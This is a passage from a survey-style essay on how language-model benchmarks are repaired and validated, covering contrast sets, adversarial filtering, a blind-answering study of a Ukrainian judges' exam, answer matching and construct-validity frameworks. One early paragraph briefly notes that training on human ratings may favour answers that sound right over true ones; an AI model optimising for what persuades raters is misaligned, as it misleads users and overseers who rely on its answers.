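- *Relational* grounding connects words to each other.
- *Communicative* grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects a system to a store of facts, such as a database.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, determines whether the representation has meaning of its own. On the paper's theory, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and was selected because it does so. Biologists explain the function of a heart similarly, by saying that hearts exist because they pump blood. Training a language model on human ratings could be such a selection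 process, because if raters prefer true answers, training will strengthen the internal states that track the facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that matches photographs with captions may learn only how the two kinds of data go together, without any of its states acquiring the function of representing the world. They also think that predicting text may be enough in some limited domains, where a network can predict well only if it keeps track of what the text is about, as with the board in Othello-GPT.

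Their argument about ratings depends on what raters reward. If people can't check an answer, they will prefer one that sounds right, and training will select for states that track what people find convincing. Running code is less open to this objection, because a program's output doesn't depend on whether anybody finds it plausible. On this theory, the case for reference may be strongest for programming, which Bender and Koller chose as the subject that a model could not learn from form.

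Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that a history of selection is not an intention, so the model's outputs would still be meaningless. That objection is about whether a model can mean something by its words. A system without intentions could still learn to recover what somebody else means, which is what Bender and Koller call understanding.

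## Changing the test items

A test is a poor measure of what a system can learn from text if surface cues give away the answers. Researchers have tried to fix such tests by editing or deleting items, writing new ones to defeat a particular model, generating items with a program, or removing the answer options.

### Small edits that change the answer

Invented details, such as a purpose, often mark a neutral hypothesis in SNLI, but an editor can break this link. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman who is crouching on a riverbank and washing dishes:

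| Version | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A woman washes dishes in the river while camping. | Neutral |
| Edited | A woman washes dishes in the river. | Entailment |

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers revise 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each pair, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In a separate task, workers rewrote only the premise.

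Rewriting the premise defeats a hypothesis-only classifier because each hypothesis then appears with three premises, once under each label, and so carries no information about the label by itself. A network that scored about 69% when given only SNLI's hypotheses did hardly better than guessing after training on hypotheses from the combined data. When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the original pairs and tested it on pairs with a revised premise, its score fell by more than 30 points.

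But people who edit test items can introduce patterns of their own. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews. An older type of network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised reviews. When they trained it on revised reviews instead, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals, so the revisions probably contained such patterns. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) object in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. Their looser, machine-written revisions sometimes worked better as training data than revisions by people.

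*Contrast sets* use similar edits for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that dataset makers slightly edit items from their own test set, usually so that the right answer changes. Each edited item keeps most of the original's wording, including any cues. For many datasets, one person can produce 1,000 edited items in about a week.

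Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a system answers the original and every edited version correctly. The last column below is the product of the two accuracies, roughly the consistency we would expect if errors on the two versions were unrelated.

| Task and system | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Consistency (%) | Product (%) |
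|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim, RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to, a grammar parser | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 |

Consistency gives little information beyond the two accuracies for BERT and RoBERTa, but it reveals a shortcut in the parser. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". When an editor changes the ending to "with great urgency", the phrase modifies "demanded". A parser that chose at random between the two words would get both versions right 25% of the time. This parser did so only 17.3% of the time, so it must often have made the same choice whatever followed "with".

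Edited items could also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, and no one answered items they had written. They lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the edited versions, whereas the systems lost between 4.6 and 15.2. Added difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the systems' losses on these datasets. It may explain more on DROP, a reading test where some of the edits added steps of reasoning.

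As with CheckList, passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can't confirm that a system has learned the right rule, because editors can't cover every possible change.

### Items chosen because a model fails them

In *adversarial filtering*, a program deletes the items that a model answers easily, on the theory that many of them are easy because of artifacts. Nobody has to identify the cue beforehand.

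The best-known version, AFLite, comes from *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large set of pronoun puzzles. Its developers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of about 53,000 items, discarded those 6,000, and used the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into a vector. AFLite uses simple classifiers to predict the answers from the vectors, deletes the items they get right most reliably, and repeats the process on what remains. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applies AFLite to existing datasets and reports that it removes even examples with cues nobody had previously identified.

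That is an advantage over editing, but the program can't determine why an item is easy. It may delete a simple negated sentence because the word "not" predicts the label, or because the model has learned to handle simple negation.

In *adversarial collection*, people write new items to fool a model. ANLI was built this way in three rounds, each with a stronger model. Dynabench, a platform for building such benchmarks, lets a broad group of people look for a reference model's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues chose not to use models when editing test items, because items made that way might reflect one model's failures instead of the task.

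### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard benchmarks are broken but reject this way of fixing them. They set out four criteria for a good benchmark:

| Criterion | Requirement | Their suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A better score means better performance on the task, across the full range of language in its domain | Have experts fill gaps in crowdsourced data, for example with contrast sets |
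| Reliable annotation | The stored answers are correct and unambiguous | Discard disputed items, or have systems predict how people's answers divide |
| Statistical power | The test can detect any difference that matters | Make the test much harder, much larger or both |
| Disincentives for bias | The benchmark doesn't reward harmful social biases | Add separate tests for particular biases |

They argue that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these criteria. It can make a test less valid by removing items that test skills those models already have, even if the task requires those skills. It also favors models whose errors differ from those of the models used to select the items. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated. If a benchmark contains only items that the first model fails, the first scores 0% and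 the second about 90%, though neither is better at the task.

Adversarial selection can also make the labels less accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a model answers 90% of the items correctly. It fails 98 of the 980 properly labelled items. It also answers about 18 of the mislabelled items correctly, but the scoring program counts those answers as failures. Keeping only the failures raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to about 16%, unless people check the items again.

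On statistical power, adversarial data do help. Bowman and Dahl point out that a difficult test can be fairly small, whereas one that systems nearly ace has to be very large. They estimate that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. That seems too high. The number of items needed is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)/\delta^2$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $\delta$ the difference to be detected, and this gives

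$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.02 / 0.001^2}{0.80 \times 0.20 / 0.01^2} \approx 12.$$

Twelve times as many items is still expensive. By their estimate, 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

Defenders of adversarial collection can reply that fixed benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Dynabench's documentation, which Bowman and Dahl quote, gives three reasons: benchmarks saturate, they have artifacts, and researchers overfit to them. For example, SuperGLUE's makers chose eight tasks on which BERT did poorly, and systems had effectively saturated all eight by 2021. Defenders can also answer the objection about favouring different models by changing the opponent in each round and keeping some ordinary items, so that the test still covers skills models have already learned.

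ANLI partly supports this reply. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results suggest that ANLI has fewer easy cues than MNLI and still has room to measure progress. But disputed labels could explain some of the low scores, and a low score doesn't show that the items cover the task. The reply is therefore convincing about saturation but less so about validity. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark.

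Their own proposal also has a limit. They defend test sets drawn from the same source as the training data, and they exclude models that learn from only a few examples from their discussion. Most large language models now receive only a prompt, so there may be no training set for the test to match.

### A filter that did not carry over

In the single-author preprint *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) examined whether a filter built with one model protects a test against another model. The study used 11,990 four-option questions, each with an official answer, from the exam for Ukrainian appeal court judges.

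One question asks what a person under 14 may do without an adult. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer has "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the Civil Code could recognise the right wording without seeing the question.

Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, each item's options without the question, eight times in random orders. Haiku chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, whereas guessing would produce fewer than one such item. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times, which would happen to only 2.7% of items by chance, and a few more for which Haiku had given too few usable answers. This left 8,128 items.

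Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 0.204 on the remaining items. This was below chance because the filter had kept the items on which Haiku tended to choose a wrong option. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items, also without the questions.

A blind score above 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has recognised anything in the options. Models favour certain positions, and the right answers are not spread evenly among them. Let $q_j$ be the share of a model's answers that go to position $j$, and $g_j$ the share of items with the right answer there. A model that chose positions without regard to content would be expected to score

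$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j g_j.$$

Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, the third 7% and the last 1%. The right answers were in those positions in 29.0%, 24.1% and 22.3% of items, so

$$H = 0.92 \times 0.290 + 0.07 \times 0.241 + 0.01 \times 0.223 \approx 0.286.$$

With unrounded shares, Ovcharov gets 0.287. Llama's actual blind score was 0.292, so its position habit explains nearly all of it. The difference between the blind score and $H$ is the excess:

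| Model | Blind score | Expected from position habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, used for the filter | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

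Twelve other models had excesses between −0.014 and +0.016. The filtered exam was therefore nearly clean for most of the models tested, but not for several of the strongest.

A second check moved the right answer through all four positions on 400 of the items. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the answer in position $j$ equals $q_j$, the probability that it picks that position, so its four accuracies must add up to 1. Sonnet scored 12% with the answer first and 65% with the answer last, which shows a strong bias toward the last position, yet its accuracies added up to 1.43. GPT-5.6's added up to 2.01.

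The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorised it. Ovcharov tested this by hiding a wrong option and asking models to reproduce it, because its wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases, which suggests that it had some exposure to the exam. But when the question was removed, it was no more likely to answer those items correctly than the others. This is fairly good evidence against memorisation, though testing an equally strong model trained before the exam was published would make it stronger.

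The filter helped somewhat with other models. On a sample of the items it removed, GPT-5.6 scored 0.789 blind and Sonnet scored 0.730. If we weight these scores by the share of items removed, GPT-5.6 would have scored about 0.60 blind on the whole exam, so filtering lowered its score by roughly 9 points. Sonnet's blind score fell by about 13 points and Haiku's by about 18.

As with ARC's science questions, some of the correct answers given without the questions may reflect knowledge that the exam should reward, such as that the law says "minor" rather than "various". Ovcharov didn't test lawyers this way, so we don't know whether people could do the same.

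The result comes from one exam and one filtering model. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies, which would remove more items, but didn't test this. A similar failure occurred with GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce models' success when they aren't shown the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on the answer choices alone, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

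### Rewriting the options

If a model can spot wrong options because they don't sound like law, the obvious fix is to replace them with real law. Ovcharov did this for 197 items, using the right answers to other questions from the same field, matched for length and type. Sonnet's score without seeing the question fell from 0.386 to 0.168, well below chance, while its score with the question fell only from 0.792 to 0.746.

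The rewritten items are much less exploitable than the originals. Ovcharov calls them just as exploitable, because someone could do the opposite of what Sonnet does, but that seems exaggerated. A test-taker who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would score $(1-0.168)/3 \approx 0.277$, barely above chance. A method that also ranked the remaining options might do better, so the rewritten items aren't neutral.

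Wrong options written by a model may make the answer easier to guess without the question than those written by people. On 113 items, Sonnet scored 0.381 without seeing the questions when it had written the wrong options and 0.274 with the human originals, though the samples are too small to be sure of a difference. Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Their fine-tuned model, which never received the questions, scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, although random guessing would score 25% and 10%, respectively.

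Some exam formats make it hard to answer from the options alone. In the four-option part of LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, the question lists several numbered statements and the options only point to them, as in "i and iii". Such an option makes no legal claim, so a model can't judge whether it sounds legally plausible. Without the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 0.228 on the 1,655 items in this part, slightly below chance.

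Pointers could still hint at the answer. If "i" appears in three of the four options, a test-taker might guess that statement i is true. More importantly, Ovcharov hid the part of the item that now contains the legal claims. A model that received the numbered statements without the problem they refer to might still recognise which ones are good law. The LEXam result shows that the options alone give these two models no useful information, but it doesn't show that the models need the rest of the question.

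### Free answers and a reference

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question also removes any cues they contain. In *answer matching*, the model being tested sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as a stored reference answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues compared several scoring methods on MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can reliably check free-form answers. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's $\pi$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

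| Scoring method | Agreement ($\pi$) |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Judging the options separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the correct 52%, but often gave credit for the wrong items. Most errors in multiple-choice scoring came from giving credit for problems that the model couldn't solve without the options.

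For subjects where no program can check the answers, people marked the models' responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The best of the models used to judge whether a response matched the reference answer agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Without answer options, models lost over 20 points on GPQA-Diamond, and some changed places in the rankings.

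Answer matching seems closer to what users want from a model. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which only 7.2% of the tasks people gave a chatbot resembled multiple-choice questions. But answer matching doesn't work for every question, because many exam questions have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their items for reasons like this, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could earn undeserved credit by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once. Raman and colleagues warn that using a language model to mark answers may introduce new biases.

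The method also does not fix problems with the question itself. A model may still have memorised the answer or be able to infer it from a cue in the question's wording.

### Items written by a program

*Procedural generation*, the method used to create GSM-Symbolic and CLADDER, addresses memorisation because a program can write new items for every test. But models can still learn patterns in the items the program writes, as the results on CLADDER's causal questions suggested.

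Clarke and colleagues tested this further by deleting probabilities needed to answer the questions. Models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Causal reasoning could not recover the missing numbers, so the remaining text must have contained clues to the answers.

These clues may not be unique to CLADDER. A simple classifier trained on superficial features of CLADDER's questions also scored 79.1% on CounterBench, where leading language models were near chance. This makes it less likely that the models failed on CounterBench because they had learned CLADDER's surface patterns, though they may have learned different patterns than the classifier did.

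Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the program and its output secret. If that is impractical, researchers should at least compare language models with a simple classifier trained on the public items. Secrecy would stop models from learning the program's patterns in advance, but it wouldn't remove the patterns.

### Removing a cue or removing items

Ovcharov contrasts the failed filter with a study by Watson and colleagues of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims. The study tested whether models could predict the outcomes or were only picking up phrases that revealed them. Watson and colleagues removed those phrases from the texts but kept the cases. The models did almost as well as before, which showed that they could predict outcomes without the phrases. Deleting the cases that contained revealing phrases would have shown only that the remaining cases had none the filter could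 detect.

The repairs to test data differ in the same way:

| Repair | What happens to the cue | Dependence on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets and counterfactual revision | It stays in the text, but stops predicting the label where editors have reversed the answer | None, if editors work without one |
| Adversarial filtering | Items go if the filtering model can exploit it | The model determines which items remain |
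| Adversarial collection | New items tend to be ones where it misleads the opponent | The model determines which items count as hard |
| Options that point into the question | The options lose their content, but the statements in the question keep theirs | None |
| Answer matching | Cues in the options disappear, but those in the question remain | A model marks the answers |
| Procedural generation | Memorised items disappear, but the program may add cues of its own | None |

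Answer matching is the strongest of these repairs for questions with one clear answer, because it removes a whole class of cues. The marking model can affect every score, but Chandak and colleagues found that rankings stayed much the same with three different marking models. Edits are better for testing whether a system relies on a particular cue.

Filtering is more useful for finding suspicious items than for certifying the ones that remain. For example, Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace the wrong options with city names, which should make the right answer obvious, and have people review the items that models still get wrong. Reviewers can then correct a bad answer key or an ambiguous question, and keep an item that is valid but hard.

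## Justifying what a score is said to mean

Several researchers want benchmark authors to state what they take a score to mean and defend that interpretation with evidence, because removing cues from test items doesn't establish what the score means.

### What benchmark authors report

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues shows how often authors do this. The reviewers searched the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language technology up to 2024 and found 2,189 papers that mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

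| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2 |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compares models with people | 32.4 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

Of the definitions, 47.8% described contested abilities or qualities, such as "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is generous, because the evidence could be as weak as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

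The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. For a random 46 papers that were reviewed twice, the mean kappa was 0.524. This version of kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $p$ is how often two reviewers agree and $k$ is the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that they agree about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but errors of this size are unlikely to hide widespread use of statistics. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

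Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and apply them to GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems:

| Recommendation | Example from the checklist | Verdict on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Measure its parts separately | Clear definition, but reading and reasoning are not separated |
| Measure only that ability | Check the effect of the answer format | Arithmetic may affect scores, so the scoring program should do it |
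| Use representative items | Include reworded versions | Varied problems, but no rewording |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare scores on the old and new versions | Written from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items secret | Needs secret items |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report uncertainty | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | Check whether another ability causes the failures | No analysis |
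| Justify construct validity | Connect the tasks to the definition | Should discuss how math problems relate to logical reasoning |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school math questions, but they want more clarity when people interpret the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

### From a loose idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels, shown here for entailment:

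| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a term | Strict logical consequence, or whatever a sensible reader would infer |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that connects the term to something observable | A hypothesis follows if a typical adult who accepts the premise would conclude that it is true |
| Measurement instrument | The materials and procedures that produce a result | The pairs, the labelling instructions, the prompt and the scoring rule |
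| Measurement | The result | 90% |

Researchers first narrow the background concept to a definition, then build an instrument that fits the definition and apply it. Finally, they check the instrument and its results for validity, and may revise the definition based on what they find.

Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups. Their definition lists patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and the measurement is the number of times these patterns occur. A disabled person might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". This omission is a fault in the definition, and people without technical training can point it out if the definition is written down. A bug that leaves one pattern out of the count is a fault in the instrument, and finding it usually takes a specialist.

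They argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept to the instrument. For example, the benchmark MATH is meant to measure "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath is meant to measure AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Scores on the two could differ because the definitions differ, even if both instruments work well. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the four levels.

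SNLI's convention that its two boat sentences describe the same boat is part of the definition, so better scoring cannot settle whether a model that doesn't follow it is wrong.

### How much evidence a claim needs

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim made about a score and ask what evidence it requires. They distinguish a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, from a *construct*, which can't. Accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

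Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer such multiple-choice questions | The questions cover these subjects well, and the result holds in the settings the claim is about |
| The model can answer scientific questions in general | In addition, GPQA scores predict accuracy on other scientific questions |
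| The model can diagnose illnesses | In addition, GPQA scores predict diagnostic accuracy, or a tested theory connects scientific with medical reasoning |
| The model can reason | In addition, GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and reflect more than knowledge or memorisation |

Experts wrote GPQA's questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which supports the narrowest claim about what a score means. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the GPQA paper that scores agree with other reasoning tests, so the broadest claim has little support.

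A benchmark that can't support a claim about reasoning may still support a narrower one. This approach is therefore more useful than calling many benchmarks "largely useless" for lack of evidence for construct validity, as Branford and Kraft do.

Even narrow claims need checking, though. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, because Olympiad problems often involve it. But the Olympiad is for school pupils and doesn't require university mathematics. The prediction may still be right, and testing models on both kinds of problem is the way to find out.

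### Testing for unwanted influences

A more detailed protocol comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*. It concerns researchers who measure social concepts using vectors that represent texts. They might define a scientific paper's novelty as the distance between its vector and that of an earlier paper. Suppose that each vector has one part for ideas, $c$, and another for everything else, $z$, such as topic and style. The squared distance between papers $i$ and $j$ is then

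$$\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2 + \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2,$$

so a paper can seem novel just because it uses different jargon.

The protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the concept, list the unwanted influences and collect texts that clearly have the quality, clearly lack it or are borderline. They then design the measure to reduce those influences, for example by comparing each text with a neutral rewrite. Finally, they report the results on up to five "Validity Cards", which cover:

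- stability under small changes to the method
- agreement with an independent measure
- independence from the unwanted influences
- separation of the texts that clearly have the quality from those that clearly lack it
- prediction of outcomes that the concept should affect

The card on unwanted influences asks whether they predict the score, and whether the score adds anything to them. The second check fits the equation

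$$L_i = \alpha + \beta \hat{C}_i + \sum_k \delta_k Z_{k,i} + u_i,$$

where $L_i$ is a person's label for text $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ is the score and the $Z_{k,i}$ are the unwanted influences. If adding the score doesn't improve the prediction of the label, the score may only be repackaging those influences.

Li and colleagues applied two of the cards to a measure of gratitude in short online comments. The measure was stable, but topic and style features predicted 78% of its variance. Those features alone identified grateful comments with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised this to 0.983.

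Some of that 78% may not be contamination. The topic features came from the words in each comment, and "thanks" is a word about gratitude as well as a possible shortcut. The measure gave high scores to "Thanks!!" but also to a sarcastic "thank you" addressed to somebody ungrateful. The protocol can show that a score depends on certain words, but people have to judge whether that dependence is appropriate.

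The same equation could work for NLI. $L_i$ would be the label people chose, $\hat{C}_i$ would be the model's probability for that label, and the $Z_{k,i}$ would include word overlap, negation and the output of a hypothesis-only classifier.

### An argument for "this model understands entailment"

Suppose that a model scores 90% on MNLI and its developers want to claim that it understands entailment. They could define this as the ability to tell, for any short English text and statement, whether a typical adult who accepts the text would conclude that the statement is true. They would then list other explanations of the score and test each one:

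| Rival explanation | Test that could exclude it | Claim that survives if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the hypothesis give away the label | Keep each hypothesis and edit the premise so that the label changes | It labels pairs correctly when they contain the usual cues |
| The model relies on word overlap | Use pairs with equal overlap, of which only half are entailments | It recognises entailment when overlap points to the right answer |
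| The model has memorised the pairs | Write new pairs after its training has ended | It does well on published pairs |
| The model judges how plausible the hypothesis is | Use premises that have surprising consequences | It recognises entailments that agree with common knowledge |
| The prompt happens to suit the model | Reword the prompt and rename the labels | It does well with this prompt |
| The pairs cover too little | Test tense, belief, quantifiers and longer texts separately | It recognises the kinds of entailment on which it did well |
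| The model can label entailments but not use them | Give it tasks that it can complete only by drawing the inference | It can classify entailments on request |

The developers should decide in advance what would count as failing, and give the same items to people to check whether the new items are harder for everyone. The model might get 97% of pairs right when the answer agrees with common knowledge and 72% when it doesn't, while people get 95% and 91%. The second kind of pair is only slightly harder for people, so the model is probably relying on plausibility.

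The developers could still claim that the model recognises entailments that agree with common knowledge. That would be of little use to an insurer, because what a policy entails can seem odd. For example, if a policy covers water damage only in rooms without plumbing, it follows that a flooded bathroom isn't covered.

Evidence from current models already supports part of this argument. The eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did very well on new pairs without the best-known cues. That doesn't show that the models can use what they infer, which is worth testing separately because of the gap between defining concepts and applying them.

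A model that passed every test might still be using a rule that nobody had thought of. People who define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent would also reject the word "understands", since none of these tests requires recovering intent. The claim that the model "recognises entailment in short English texts" would be easier to defend than the claim that it "understands".

### Correlations across benchmarks

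Benchmark scores can also be compared across many models. *Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between tests. With one factor and standardised scores, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's *loading*, meaning how strongly it reflects the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is then $\lambda_j\lambda_k$.

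*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies this method to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a similar general factor in 591 models and 12 tests, with a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Burnell and others that found three factors and a mean correlation of 0.56. The number of factors depends partly on researchers' rule for deciding which ones to keep.

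The correlations alone don't support the neuropsychological study's conclusion that many benchmarks measure the same construct, since different abilities can improve together as models grow, much as children's reading and running both improve with age.

The number of parameters can explain only part of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated about 0.6 with it. If this factor explains all the correlations between tests, a typical test has a loading of $\sqrt{0.73} \approx 0.85$ and correlates about $0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.51$ with the number of parameters. Among models of equal size, the correlation between two tests would then be about

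$$\frac{0.73 - 0.51^2}{1 - 0.51^2} \approx 0.63.$$

The rest could come from training data, from a shared ability or from a shared method such as multiple choice.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes checking that reasoning scores are uncorrelated with distinct abilities, such as social intelligence. If the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, hardly any pair would pass. It seems more realistic to require that, among models of similar general ability, an NLI benchmark correlate more strongly with other tests of inference than with tests of knowledge.

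Saturation is another obstacle, because scores that barely differ can't correlate strongly with anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks. Correlations are therefore better for showing that a claim that two benchmarks measure separate abilities is unsupported than for showing which ability either one measures.

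### Looking inside the model

Lee and colleagues argue that explanations of a model's internal workings can serve as evaluations if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An experiment must be able to prove the explanation wrong, the explanation must hold in repeated studies and on other kinds of text, and it must let researchers predict failures before anyone observes them.

They rate four families of methods against these standards:

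| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal vectors into many features, few of them active at once | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which make a network work out concepts chosen by experts before it answers | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives to each word | No | No | No |
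| Probes, like those used on Othello-GPT | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three. For example, one feature seemed to control a model's refusals in chats, but this did not carry over to ordinary web text.

To illustrate a deeper problem, Lee and colleagues describe a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. Suppose a neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or simply "male". We can't tell which from the training data, because every doctor in them is a man.

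The same problem would arise in the argument about entailment. A feature that is active for entailed pairs in MNLI might represent entailment or word overlap, which usually occur together there. To find out which, researchers would need pairs where one occurs without the other, like those in HANS. Researchers who inspect a model therefore still need well-designed items, but they can also test whether a feature affects the answers by changing it, as they did with the board representation in Othello-GPT.

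### Cost, empty checklists and disputed definitions

A full validity argument takes work. The one above needs seven tests, several of which require new items and human answers. Wallach and colleagues reply that researchers who already think about their assumptions can write them down fairly easily, and that changing current practice will take a lot of work whatever the method. The amount of work also depends on the claim. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested two rival explanations with 368 new pairs and 14 volunteers, which took little work compared with building MNLI.

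A more serious worry is that authors will fill in a checklist without changing their claims. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven fully reported reliability, but only one fully established agreement with an independent measure, and none fully showed that its score was distinct from unwanted influences. These ratings may be unreliable, since Li and colleagues recommend independent double-coding for future work. Still, the pattern suggests that authors report the evidence that is easiest to produce. A checklist that counted completed boxes would reward this. Authors would find it harder to rely on routine statistics if they were asked which result would make them narrow their claim.

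No protocol can settle what "reasoning" or "understanding" ought to mean. Wallach and colleagues' framework exposes disagreements over definitions, and Salaudeen and colleagues' approach sometimes avoids them by replacing the construct with a criterion. Researchers who want to know whether models reason can't do this, so they have to choose a definition and accept that others will reject it. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues say only that the standard should be higher when more is at stake.

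### Signs of a change in practice

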